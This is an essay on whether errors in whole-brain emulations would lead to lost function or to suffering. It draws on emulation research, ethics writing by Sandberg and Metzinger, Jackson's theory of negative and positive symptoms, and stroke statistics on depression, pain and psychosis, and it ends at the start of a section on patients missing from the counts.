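# Whether errors in a brain emulation lead to silence or to suffering

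## Brain emulation and the two ways it could go wrong

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model built from a scan of a particular brain and meant to reproduce how that brain works. The idea rests on the view that what a brain remembers, decides and perhaps feels depends on how its cells affect one another. On this view, software with the same pattern of cause and effect should remember, decide and perhaps feel too. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, opened the ethical discussion with *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes his definition, which requires the model to be "so faithful to the original" that it has essentially the same internal causal structure when it runs.

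That clause about causal structure separates an emulation from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The report takes this distinction from the field's founding roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

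The first emulations will contain errors. A fault in an imitation does little more than produce wrong answers, but a fault in an emulation is in the copied machinery, the part that would produce experience if anything did. It might remove functions, leaving a copy that can't see or speak, or one with no inner life at all. Or it might cause pain, fear and hallucination. Damage to living brains does both, and neurologists call the lost functions negative symptoms and the additions positive symptoms.

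### How to make an emulation

The work has three steps: scanning, reconstruction and simulation (which here just means running the model).

Scanning ideally starts while the animal is alive, with recordings of its neurons' activity. The rest of the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show single synapses, the contacts through which neurons influence each other. In reconstruction, software aligns the images and follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. For the simulation, modellers write equations for each neuron and synapse. Some use simple units that add up their input and fire at a threshold, while others track the flow through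 individual types of ion channel. They tune the parameters until the model reproduces the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they had held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The weak point in brain emulation is the step from wiring diagram to running model. An electron microscope shows which neurons touch but very little of the chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it, and which channels a cell has. Those details determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Where modellers lack recordings, they must infer the missing values from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues point out leaves a lot undetermined. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, calls this the "functionalization problem" and considers it the field's main challenge today.

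Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for several adult fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, against an estimated $16,500 for the original worm. Nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift the working state of whole brain regions. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), only parts of the mouse brain have been modeled, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The same article describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, run on 14,000 graphics processors. But no one has a synapse-level map of a human brain, so the simulation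 doesn't copy the wiring of any actual person's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a fly connectome running in software and driving a simulated body. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint without peer review, calls this the first complete biological connectome to do so and gives mouse and human as the next targets. "First" is debatable, since Zanichelli and colleagues already describe worm models with bodies, and a moving body doesn't show that the dynamics inside match the fly's.

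### Random, structured and systematic errors

Three kinds of mistake can enter a copy, and they probably have quite different effects.

Random errors are independent mistakes in single neurons or synapses, with no common direction. For example, the tracing software misses a thin branch in one place and joins two separate neurons in another, so the copy has missing and extra connections scattered through it.

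A structured error stays within one region, pathway or cell type. For example, if a run of brain slices tears, the copy may lack one nucleus, a compact cluster of neurons with a shared function, but be accurate everywhere else.

A systematic error is the same mistake made everywhere. The standard example is a copy in which every inhibitory synapse, the kind one neuron uses to quiet another, is 5% too weak.

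Shared errors in a neuron's inputs change its total input more than independent errors of the same size. If a neuron receives 1,000 equally strong inputs and each is wrong by an independent amount, typically 5%, the errors largely cancel. The total is then typically off by 5% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.16%. If all 1,000 inputs are 5% too weak, the total is 5% too low. This calculation covers only the input to one cell, not how a whole network reacts, but it makes a small shared error look more worrying than a larger independent one.

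The way people make emulations also seems to favour shared mistakes. Proofreaders can catch a misjoined branch by looking at the images, but they can't see whether the rule for turning a synapse's size into its strength is wrong. Modellers who adopt a wrong rule will apply it to every synapse of that type. Only a comparison with activity recorded from living brains would reveal the error, and those recordings are the scarcest data. I infer this from the method, since nobody has counted the errors in a finished emulation of a mammal.

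### Silence and suffering

People who say that a botched emulation would be "silent" can mean two things. They can mean that it has lost some function of the original brain, such as forming new memories or moving the left arm. Or they can make the much stronger claim that it has no experience, so there is nothing it is like to be the emulation, just as most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a calculator. An emulation can be silent in either sense without being silent in the other.

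Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it, including pain, fear and despair. Philosophers and psychologists use "valence" for whether an experience feels good or bad, so suffering is experience with negative valence. In a LessWrong thread on a draft of Sandberg's paper, *Ethics of brain emulation*, a commenter offers the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition of pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience linked to actual or potential tissue damage, "or described in terms of such damage". An emulation has no tissue to damage, but the last phrase means the definition could still cover an emulation that had such an experience. The definition relies on the reader already knowing what "unpleasant" is like, and another commenter quotes the draft as conceding that we don't yet have a good understanding of what suffering is.

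Function and experience can come apart in both directions:

| | The copy suffers | The copy has no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Function kept | It talks and plans normally, while a faulty pain pathway hurts it all day | It talks and plans normally, and there is nothing it is like to be it |
| Function lost | It cannot move or speak, and it is terrified | It cannot move or speak, and nobody is there |

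(The grid leaves out copies whose experience is neutral or pleasant. There may be plenty of those, and some may lack functions too.)

The bottom row is the troubling one because an engineer who watches only the output can't tell the two copies apart. One LessWrong commenter argues that anyone who defines suffering by visible behaviour would have to stop caring about paralysed people. Looking for activity inside the copy doesn't settle the question either, because in a generalised epileptic seizure vast numbers of neurons fire together and the person is normally unconscious.

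Sceptics would put every emulation, good or bad, in the right-hand column. Chomanski summarises a 2022 argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model at the level of neurons and synapses could get every function right and feel nothing, in which case errors could hardly make it suffer. The question of whether errors lead to silence or to suffering therefore arises only if a faithful emulation would have experience, which remains contested.

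### Who raised the worry

Sandberg explicitly considered damaged copies. "Early brain scans might be flawed," he told a reporter for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, and the result could be brain-damaged emulations that we have a duty to look after. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he wrote that if it would be wrong to switch off a biological person in a certain state, it is wrong to switch off the emulation too. Researchers could then end up with a large population of emulation "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. In a talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he added that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes; both would be true of an emulation that was terrified and could not speak.

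Koene lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical problems of the field. In model selection, modellers try out candidate versions and keep the best, so flawed copies may be a routine by-product of getting to a good one.

Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* describes this as treating emulations like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Under this principle, pinching the tail of an emulated mouse is as cruel as pinching the tail of a live one. Sandberg doesn't claim to know that the emulated mouse feels it. He reasons that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so it's better to be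 safe than sorry.

The principle works best for accurate copies. When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would count as evidence against experience, he said a simple case would be internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would suggest that the model isn't close at all. But copying errors might be expected to cause such abnormal activity. So the worse the copy, the weaker the presumption that it feels what the animal feels, and the principle offers no alternative presumption. Sandberg seems to have noticed this difficulty. He added that if the emulation had the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, there would likely be no consciousness, "but now we are getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

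In a passage of *Being No One* (2003) reproduced by Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists have deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. He argues that no ethics committee would allow such engineering, yet the first machines to meet the minimal conditions for consciousness would also have all kinds of deficits, would experience them, and would have no one to speak for them. Chomanski groups Metzinger with John Basl and Sander Beckers, who also suspect that researchers could unintentionally create suffering on an enormous scale, partly through engineering errors and partly because they couldn't tell when a system had become conscious. Metzinger later concluded that such research should stop under a global moratorium.

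Metzinger's argument is weaker than it first looks, because to "suffer from" a deficit, in the medical sense, only means to have it. Someone born without a sense of smell has a deficit and may be entirely content. So even if a crude conscious machine experienced its deficits, the experience wouldn't necessarily be bad. An emulation might be worse off than Metzinger's machine, because it copies a brain that once had the missing function and may remember having it, but that is also a guess.

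### Has anyone argued for one answer?

No one seems to have made a sustained case that copying errors would mostly produce silence, or that they would mostly produce suffering. The nearest thing to a forecast comes from Carl Shulman, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. He expects that if experimenters altered an emulation to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, most alterations would leave it "cognitively impaired or mentally ill". Impairment is loss of function and mental illness very often involves suffering, so his phrase covers both outcomes without estimating how often each would occur. He is also describing deliberate changes to a working copy, not errors made in copying.

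*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that develops a brain emulation called Emma. OpenMind could monitor Emma and keep her out of states associated with pain in humans. But for much of her training she would be in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscience might offer no guidance. A faulty emulation is in the same position, so a monitor that recognises only human pain might miss its pain. The example also counts against Sandberg's suggestion of leaving the pain system out of the simulation. Developing Emma with a disabled pain centre would probably damage her ability to function, which would be bad for her. In the terms used above, Sandberg's remedy is a deliberate structured error, and it's not obvious that it would remove only pain.

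The gap may exist partly because different groups have written about each half of the question. Zanichelli and colleagues, who know where the errors would come from, expressly leave out consciousness and ethics. The ethicists say that errors could cause suffering but mostly don't say which errors, or how. In the publisher's release *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg lists whether emulations are accurate enough to be useful and whether they can suffer as separate open questions.

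His principle gives a way to start joining the two if we compare a faulty copy with an animal or person that has the same damage, rather than with the healthy original. Many people with damaged brains can describe what it is like.

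## Negative and positive symptoms in damaged nervous systems

The terms negative and positive symptom come from John Russell Reynolds, a London physician who used them in an 1861 book on epilepsy. He counted both excesses and distortions of the body's normal properties as positive symptoms. According to Pearce's *Positive and negative cerebral symptoms* (2004), Reynolds classed paralysis, loss of sensation and coma as negative, and jerking limbs, hallucinations and paranoid delusions as positive. He also classed pain as positive.

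Reynolds's two lists resemble silence and suffering, but he sorted symptoms by whether they were losses or additions, not by how they felt. Paralysis is a negative symptom that may cause despair, and a twitching eyelid is a positive symptom that hardly bothers anyone. According to *Primary and Secondary Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia* (2022), he held that disease could abolish any function, including memory and motivation, and that losses and additions could occur together.

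Reynolds also noticed that a lesion, or patch of damaged tissue, doesn't directly cause the symptoms doctors observe. John Hughlings Jackson, who worked at the same London hospital for epilepsy and paralysis, noticed this too and built a theory on it. Dead tissue is inactive, so the loss of its function can explain why an arm no longer moves, but if the arm jerks, living tissue is making it jerk. An emulation with positive symptoms would therefore need a good deal of working machinery.

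Jackson based his theory on the evolutionary ideas of the philosopher Herbert Spencer. *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes three levels of the nervous system, each of which represents the body's movements and sensations in a more elaborate form than the level below. The higher levels suppress the lower ones. In *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884), Jackson described disease as evolution in reverse, or dissolution. Damage removes the highest functions first, which produces the negative symptoms. The lower levels are no longer suppressed, and their activity produces the positive symptoms. On this theory, most patients should show both. For example, someone with a stroke in the motor cortex often can't move the fingers deliberately, while the reflexes in the same arm become unusually strong.

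### Spinal cord injury, from the first day onwards

A cut through the spinal cord can produce first a loss and then an addition in the same limbs, without any further injury.

On the first day after the spinal cord is cut, everything below the cut is limp. The person can't move or feel their legs, and a tap below the kneecap produces no kick. Doctors call this stage spinal shock. Some simple reflexes usually return within days, and the knee jerk typically takes weeks. Over the following weeks and months, reflexes become stronger than normal. The knee jerk becomes violent, the muscles stiffen when stretched, and the touch of a bedsheet or a full bladder can make both legs jerk upwards. The person still can't move the legs deliberately, so they now have both a negative symptom, paralysis, and a positive one, spasticity.

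Marshall Hall, the physiologist who taught Reynolds, had already described diminished function followed by augmented function. He thought the spinal cord could produce movement without the brain. In 1841 the *Medico-Chirurgical Review* printed his summary of animal experiments in an account of his book *On the Diseases and Derangements of the Nervous System*. Lesions of the brain produced only paralysis, while lesions of the cord, or of the medulla just above it, produced convulsions or paralysis, depending on their severity.

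Physiologists can now explain the delay fairly well. Fibres running down from the brain supply the cord with steady excitation as well as inhibition, and the cut removes both. Without the excitation, the motor neurons (the cells that drive the muscles) are so far below their firing threshold that reflex signals can't set them off. The loss of inhibition has no visible effect while the cells are this far below threshold.

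In the days and weeks after a spinal cord injury, the motor neurons below it become easier to excite. Surviving nerve fibres grow new connections. In rats, some receptors that used to respond to serotonin from the brain become active without it. The motor neurons also pump out less chloride, which weakens the inhibition that remains within the cord. Once the neurons can fire again, ordinary reflex signals produce spasms because the inhibition from the brain is missing. Spasticity therefore has at least two causes, the loss of inhibition from the brain and the cord's own overcorrection.

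After spinal shock, a frog's reflexes return within minutes, a cat's within hours or days, and a human's can take weeks. The usual explanation for the difference is that the human cord depends more on the brain for steady excitation. A region that normally depends on strong outside input can evidently fall silent without it, even if its own wiring is intact.

The positive symptoms of a spinal cord injury also differ in how they feel to the patient. If the cord is completely cut, the person may learn that their legs are jerking only by looking at them. But many people with cord injuries have a burning pain that seems to come from the numb part of the body. Of these two symptoms, only the pain is bad in itself.

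### Four routes to a positive symptom

The plainest route to positive symptoms is release, in which damage removes whatever held an activity in check. *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (Wiest, 2012) gives several examples. Newborn babies grip anything that touches their palm. This reflex disappears as the frontal cortex matures, and it can return in adults with extensive frontal damage or Alzheimer's disease. Some patients with frontal lesions show utilization behaviour, picking up and using any object in front of them even after the examiner asks them to stop. Other patients laugh or cry uncontrollably, probably because a lesion has cut the pathways from the motor cortex to a brainstem centre for laughing and crying. Some circuits for rage and fear may be under similar restraint.

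Release happens only if the restrained circuit is intact from input to output and still receives enough excitation to fire. Damage that destroys the circuit along with its restraint therefore causes no release. Damage that removes both the restraint and the excitation also causes none, at least at first, as in spinal shock.

Injured cells can also produce symptoms by firing abnormally. Jackson saw that damage in the same place could cause either epilepsy or paralysis. The opposite hand is paralysed if a patch of motor cortex dies, and convulses if the cells there survive but discharge in bursts. Hall had earlier drawn a rougher version of this contrast for the whole cerebrum, which he said produces delirium when irritated, coma when compressed and paralysis when torn. The stump of a cut nerve may also grow into a tangle of fibres that fires without any stimulus, and the patient feels pain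 in a part of the body that may no longer be there.

Jackson's *Remarks on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1887) describes the effects of a severe epileptic discharge as very crude but spread over the whole body, as if every part were trying to act at once. Jackson also thought the highest centres had the most fibres and cells, so destroying a small part of them should cause little paralysis, while a discharge starting there should cause an especially strong convulsion. If he was right, a small fault in these centres might go unnoticed if it silences cells but be very noticeable if it excites them.

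This route requires the faulty cells to be alive, with working ion channels and connections to healthy tissue that can carry the discharge further. A modeller could create the equivalent of injured cells in an emulation by giving a type of neuron too many sodium channels, so that it fires without input.

Positive symptoms can also come from homeostatic plasticity, the slow adjustment by which neurons restore their usual level of activity after it changes. When experimenters use a drug to block all firing in a dish of rat cortical neurons for two days, the synapses between the neurons strengthen. After they wash the drug out, the neurons fire more than they did before.

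A neuron can restore its average activity without restoring its normal behaviour. Suppose it has 1,000 equally strong inputs that fire independently, and damage removes 400 of them. To bring its average input back to normal, it must make the other 600 about 1.67 times as strong (1 divided by 0.6). Random fluctuations in its total input are then about 29% larger than before, because they grow by a factor of 1 divided by the square root of 0.6. Real neurons adjust in more complicated ways, but this example shows how a cell with a normal average can still be too easy to set off.

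Overcorrection requires time, surviving inputs that can be strengthened, and some process that detects the cell's own activity. The adjustment takes hours or days in cultured neurons and weeks or months in an injured spinal cord.

The last route is the brain filling in missing input. Everyone has a small blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody sees a hole because the visual system fills it in from the surroundings. After a large loss of sight, some people see patterns, faces or whole costumed figures, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Most amputees feel a phantom of the missing limb. In each case the cortex that normally interprets signals from the eye or limb is still active, and it produces an experience of the usual sort from very little input. If the visual cortex is lost too, the person may see nothing, not even hallucinations.

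Filling in requires intact higher brain areas with their learned connections, and some internal activity for those areas to process. It can overlap with overcorrection. Charles Bonnet hallucinations often begin days or weeks after the loss of sight, which would fit a visual cortex that has increased its own sensitivity. Models of hallucination have used both mechanisms. By contrast, people fill in the blind spot as soon as they close one eye.

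### What an emulation without plasticity could show

Many brain models keep the strength of every synapse fixed throughout a run. An emulation built this way could show release as soon as it started, if the released circuit had enough excitation. It could show abnormal discharge if an error made some cells unstable. It could also do some filling in, because the copied wiring would include the learned connections. But it couldn't overcorrect, so it would lack whatever part of hallucination or phantom pain depends on slow adjustment.

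If tracing software missed the fibres that run down from the brain, an emulated spinal cord with fixed connections would stay in spinal shock indefinitely. The cortex relies on a steady supply of neuromodulators from the brainstem to stay responsive, so an emulation without them might be quiet for the same reason that a freshly cut cord is, however accurate its wiring. Nobody has tested this in a copy of a mammal's brain, but it is a reason to expect more loss of function in early emulations than in patients with comparable damage.

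Modellers could overcorrect an emulation when they tune it to match recordings, even if it has no plasticity of its own. If the emulation is too quiet because it lacks a pathway, the obvious fix is to make the neurons more excitable or raise the background input. An injured spinal cord does roughly the same thing, and the modellers' fix could go wrong in the same way, producing an emulation whose average firing rates look normal but which reacts far too strongly to small signals.

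Leaving out plasticity doesn't make an emulation safer, either. Patients recover from strokes partly because their brains reorganise, and homeostatic plasticity also turns activity down where it is too high. If an emulation without plasticity were in pain from the start, neither process could relieve it.

Even if an emulation includes plasticity, test runs may be too short to show its effects. Spasticity takes about a month to develop in a patient, so an emulation running a hundred times slower than a real brain would need more than seven years of computing to reach the same point. According to the review of negative symptoms in schizophrenia, Jackson thought negative symptoms were stable and positive ones periodic. A ten-minute test could therefore reliably detect a lost function but miss a seizure.

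### How well Jackson's scheme holds up

Jackson's scheme distinguishes functions that disappear from functions that appear, but it gives little guidance on whether the resulting symptoms feel good or bad. Someone whose hand grips whatever touches it may not mind. Some people rely on the stiffness of their spastic legs to stand up. Many people with Charles Bonnet syndrome find their hallucinations neutral or even entertaining once they know the cause, though others find them frightening. Patients who cry uncontrollably after brain damage often report that they aren't sad, or that the crying is out of proportion to what they feel.

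Some positive symptoms may involve no feeling. Hall described a stroke patient in a deep coma who didn't react to pinpricks on the cheek, hand and thigh. When Hall pricked the edge of the nostril, the muscles that lift it contracted at once. He called this the "cynic spasm" and thought it was similar to the sardonic laugh, the fixed grin seen in some convulsions. The patient couldn't confirm that there was no feeling, but the case is a reason for caution about inferring pain from a grimace, whether the face is human or simulated.

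Wiest contrasts Jackson's hierarchical view of the brain with the theories of two twentieth-century psychologists, Donald Hebb and Karl Lashley, who explained brain function by networks of cells spread across the cortex, with no hierarchy. He sides with Jackson, noting that later studies didn't confirm Lashley's idea that memories are spread widely over the cortex, and that imaging suggests a hierarchy from the front of the frontal lobe to its back. But he also records objections to the most famous descendant of Jackson's scheme, Paul MacLean's "triune brain", in which a mammalian brain and a newer cortex sit on top of a reptilian one. Critics call it too simple and inconsistent with current evolutionary theory. Even the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who defended it as a useful overview, conceded that pathways can be found from any part of the brain to any other.

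Damage can release suppressed activity even when the damaged region isn't at the top of a hierarchy. For example, damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, can make a patient's arm fling about wildly, because the nucleus is part of a loop that normally limits movement. Predicting what an error in an emulation would release therefore requires knowing which circuits are constantly inhibited and where that inhibition comes from, not just the evolutionary age of each brain region.

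The claim that the highest functions go first is more important for emulations, but less certain. *John Hughlings Jackson* (Trimble, 2018) lists the distinction between local and uniform dissolution among Jackson's four main principles. Local dissolution comes from disease in one part of the nervous system. Uniform dissolution comes from something that acts evenly on the whole system. Jackson's example was alcohol, which affects judgment well before it stops breathing. Structured errors in an emulation resemble local dissolution, while random and systematic errors occur everywhere and are closer to uniform dissolution. If the comparison holds, an emulation with errors throughout would lose its most complex abilities while its simpler ones kept running.

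Jackson placed consciousness in the highest centres, so on his theory widespread damage should affect it early. A footnote to his 1887 paper quotes the psychiatrist Charles Mercier: "Coma is a fulminant form of insanity; insanity is a lingering form of coma." Mercier meant that both begin in the highest centres, and that coma is the sudden, severe version. On this view, a very inaccurate emulation would be closer to silence and a slightly inaccurate one closer to disturbance. This is plausible but rests on analogy. Some local damage also doesn't follow this pattern. A small lesion in the upper brainstem can cause coma while the whole cortex, which includes Jackson's highest level, is undamaged. Errors in an emulation also needn't strengthen inhibition, as alcohol does, and could instead weaken it everywhere.

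Jackson's claim that released functions are simpler than the lost ones has lasted better. *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes the released functions as less organised, less definite and more general. People with spinal cord injuries, for example, lose the ability to walk and get spasms. On this view, a damaged emulation would be more likely to stiffen, grip or cry out than to develop an intricate delusion. Its experience could still be severe, because simple experiences include burning pain.

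There are exceptions. Utilization behaviour can involve skilled actions, such as lighting a cigarette, and Charles Bonnet hallucinations can be more detailed than anything the person still sees. Jackson himself described a "dreamy state" in some epileptic patients, who were only partly aware of the room around them but also unusually aware of some earlier surroundings. He called this "mental diplopia", or double vision of the mind. The patients could describe both experiences afterwards.

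## How often brain damage brings distress

Reynolds and Jackson described the symptoms that brain damage can cause but didn't count how many patients had each one. Most later counts are of stroke patients, in whom a blocked or burst artery has killed the brain tissue it supplied. Stroke is a natural equivalent of a structured error, because a patch of brain stops working while the rest keeps its wiring. It is also common, and most survivors can say how they feel.

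The best figures are for depression. *Prevalence and natural history of depression after stroke* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 77 studies with 27,401 patients. The figure for anxiety comes from *Prevalence, Trajectory, and Factors Associated With Patient-Reported Nonmotor Outcomes After Stroke* (Ozkan, Ambler and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 279 studies on ten kinds of problem. There is much less evidence on psychosis (delusions or hallucinations). *Poststroke psychosis* (Stangeland, Orgeta and Bell, 2018) found only four studies that measured how common it was.

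There are only rough estimates of how often mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, follows a stroke. The conference abstract *Post-stroke mania* (Ortega, 2022) puts the rate below 2%. The case report *A Rare Presentation of Late-Onset Mania Following Right-Sided Lacunar Infarct* puts it below 1% and mentions three cases in a group of 661 stroke patients. *Apathy, Cognitive Impairment, and Social Support Contribute to Participation* quotes earlier estimates for apathy, a loss of motivation, and *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* does the same for central pain, which comes from damage to the brain's pathways for bodily sensation.

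| Condition | Lost or added | How common | Basis | Time after stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Lost | About 80% | Common clinical estimate | First days |
| Aphasia (loss of language) | Lost | About a third | Estimate cited by Liu and colleagues | Mostly first days |
| Apathy | Lost | 34% | Estimate quoted in *Apathy, Cognitive Impairment, and Social Support Contribute to Participation* | Varied |
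| Depression | Both | 27% | Liu and colleagues: 77 studies, 27,401 patients | Days to years |
| Anxiety | Added | 27% | Ozkan and colleagues: 32 studies | 30 days to 10 years |
| Central pain | Added | 11% | Pooled estimate quoted in *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain*; about 20,700 patients | Mostly within a year |
| Seizures | Added | 7% early, 10% later | 128 pooled studies | First week; after first week |
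| Hallucinations | Added | 5% | Stangeland and colleagues: 3 studies | Admission to months later |
| Delusions | Added | 5% | Stangeland and colleagues: 4 studies | Admission to months later |
| Mania | Added | Under 2% | Ortega: estimate from a short review | Varied |

These percentages are rough. The rate of depression, for example, is 24% when clinicians interview patients and 29% when patients fill in questionnaires. Liu and colleagues suggest that poor sleep, appetite and attention, which a stroke can cause directly, may raise questionnaire scores. They also found signs that small studies with low rates were less likely to be published. But the 27% figure is the share of patients who are depressed when assessed, and about 38% are depressed at some point in the first year.

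### Losses and additions

Weakness is about three times as common as depression or anxiety after a stroke, and the other unpleasant states are rarer still. So most patients lose some function, and a large minority develop something unpleasant. The rows can't be added together, because many patients are both anxious and depressed, and some have pain as well.

Depression is hard to place in this scheme because losing interest in food, work and friends is a negative symptom in Reynolds's sense, but hopelessness is something added. Apathy involves a similar loss of interest without the hopelessness. The review *Post-Stroke Neuropsychiatric Complications* treats emotional distress as the key difference between the two conditions. Depressed and apathetic patients may look the same, sitting in a chair and starting nothing, although the depressed ones are miserable and the apathetic ones don't much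 mind.

An engineer with an unresponsive emulation would face a similar problem. Apathy affects roughly a third of patients and depression roughly a quarter, so a doctor has to consider both as explanations for a patient's inactivity. *Treatment of apathy in stroke patients* reports that the two often occur together. The doctor can usually find out whether a patient has either or both by asking.

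Pain after stroke also has more than one source. Ozkan and colleagues found some kind of pain in 28.6% of survivors, well above the 11% for central pain. Much of the rest comes from the body, such as the shoulder of a weak arm. *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* describes muscle and joint pain as the most common kind after stroke. An emulation with no body, or only a crude simulated one, wouldn't have a strained shoulder, so the rate of central pain is the better guide.

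Even 11% may be too high. In the largest single study of central pain, 2.7% of 15,754 stroke patients had it after a year. In one population-based study, 3.5% of patients definitely had it. But about half of patients develop central pain after a stroke in the thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex, or in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The estimates for these two sites come from only 93 and 216 patients. Still, they suggest that a small structured error on a sensory pathway could be much more dangerous than a larger one elsewhere.

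### Depression and mania

Most of the added states in the table, such as hallucinations and seizures, aren't clearly pleasant or unpleasant. Depression and anxiety feel bad almost by definition. Mania often feels good, at least at first, although some manic people are mainly irritable. So comparing depression with mania is the clearest way to see whether damage tends to lower or raise mood.

After a stroke, depression is at least 13 times as common as mania, at 27% against less than 2%. If we use the three cases of mania among 661 patients instead, the ratio is about 60 to 1. If errors in an emulation worked like strokes, many more copies would end up depressed than manic.

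Some of those depressed patients would have been depressed even without a stroke. Naghedi, Delgado-Mederos and Vives-Bauza (2025), in *Stroke Survivors Have Almost Three Times Higher Risk of Depression*, pooled 26 studies and found that stroke survivors had 2.71 times the odds of depression of people who hadn't had a stroke. A depression rate of 27% means odds of 27 to 73, or 0.37. Dividing by 2.71 gives odds of 0.136, or a rate of about 12%. Stroke therefore accounts for about 15 of the 27 percentage points, though this is a rough calculation that combines two separate analyses. Ojagbemi, Akpa and colleagues (2017), in *Depression after Stroke in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found a similar gap, with depression in 31% of survivors and 13.9% of healthy controls.

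The same correction makes mania look different, because it rarely begins in old age. If one older person in a thousand would have become manic without a stroke, three cases in 661 would be a four- to fivefold rise, which is larger than the relative rise in depression. The one in a thousand is a guess, and three cases are too few to settle anything. But depression may be so much more common than mania after a stroke more because it was already more common than because damage tends to lower mood. This matters for understanding what damage does to a brain, but less for estimating how many damaged copies would feel bad, which depends on the absolute numbers.

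Doctors screen stroke patients for depression but not for being slightly more cheerful than before. They would notice mania anyway, but they can easily miss mild contentment. The true ratio of bad to good mood changes is therefore probably smaller than 13 to 1, though good changes would outnumber bad ones only if a great many patients had become happier without doctors noticing.

### Reaction or lesion

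Some researchers think that depression after stroke is mainly a reaction to disability, such as being unable to speak or to dress without help. Others think that the lesion causes it more directly, by damaging circuits that regulate mood.

*Mood disorder as a specific complication of stroke* (Folstein, Maiberger and McHugh, 1977) compared 20 stroke patients with 10 orthopaedic patients who had similar levels of disability but no brain damage. Nine of the stroke patients were depressed, against one of the orthopaedic patients. This supports the theory that the lesion itself, rather than the disability, causes depression. But the groups were small, and someone with a broken hip can usually expect more recovery than someone with a paralysed arm.

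Aben and colleagues (2003) found evidence to the contrary in a larger comparison, which followed 190 people after a first stroke and 200 after a heart attack. In the first year, 37.8% of the stroke patients and 25% of the heart patients became depressed, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, sex and level of handicap.

If strokes cause depression by damaging a mood circuit, strokes in that circuit should cause more depression than strokes elsewhere. *Post-Stroke Neuropsychiatric Complications* links depression to lesions towards the front of the left hemisphere, an idea that goes back several decades. Carson and colleagues pooled the evidence in *Depression after stroke and lesion location* (2000) and couldn't confirm the link. Patients with left-sided strokes were 0.95 times as likely to be depressed as those with right-sided strokes. Patients with left frontal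 strokes were 1.17 times as likely to be depressed as all other stroke patients, but the margin of error included no difference. This counts against that circuit, but it doesn't rule out a more widespread effect on the brain, such as inflammation or the loss of long connections.

Both theories predict more depression early on, when the injury and the disability are newest, so the timing doesn't decide between them. According to Liu and colleagues, 71% of the depression in the first year begins within three months. Naghedi and colleagues found that the odds of depression were 4.08 times normal in the first year and 2.28 times normal after that. They also found a larger relative increase in younger patients, which would fit either a reaction to losing more of one's expected life or a younger brain responding differently to damage.

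Psychosis gives the lesion theory better support. In about 8% of the patients in Stangeland and colleagues' review, psychosis was the only prominent symptom of a stroke that a scan later revealed. These patients had no obvious disability to react to. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the real share is probably lower.

I think both causes are real and that disability explains much of the depression. If distress is mostly a reaction to disability, any error that removes an ability could distress an emulation, provided it notices the loss and cares about it. An emulation too damaged to notice anything would be safe from this kind of distress. If distress comes directly from the lesion, an error could cause it even in an emulation that doesn't understand its situation, but only if the error affects certain circuits.

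In a third, intermediate case, distress appears when patients face demands they can no longer meet. Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated brain-injured soldiers from the First World War, called this a "catastrophic reaction". *Psychopathology of organic brain disorders* (Calderón and Toro, 2024) gives the example of a person with dementia who is at ease when a cognitive test starts and becomes agitated when the questions get too hard. The patient usually doesn't notice this change. Goldstein's patients avoided such situations by keeping to strict routines and withdrawing from other people. An emulation under test couldn't do that. Engineers would presumably give it one task after another to find out what was broken, and Goldstein saw catastrophic reactions under those conditions.

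### Patients missing from the counts

All these figures describe people who lived long enough to be assessed and could answer questions, so they leave out most of the patients closest to silence.

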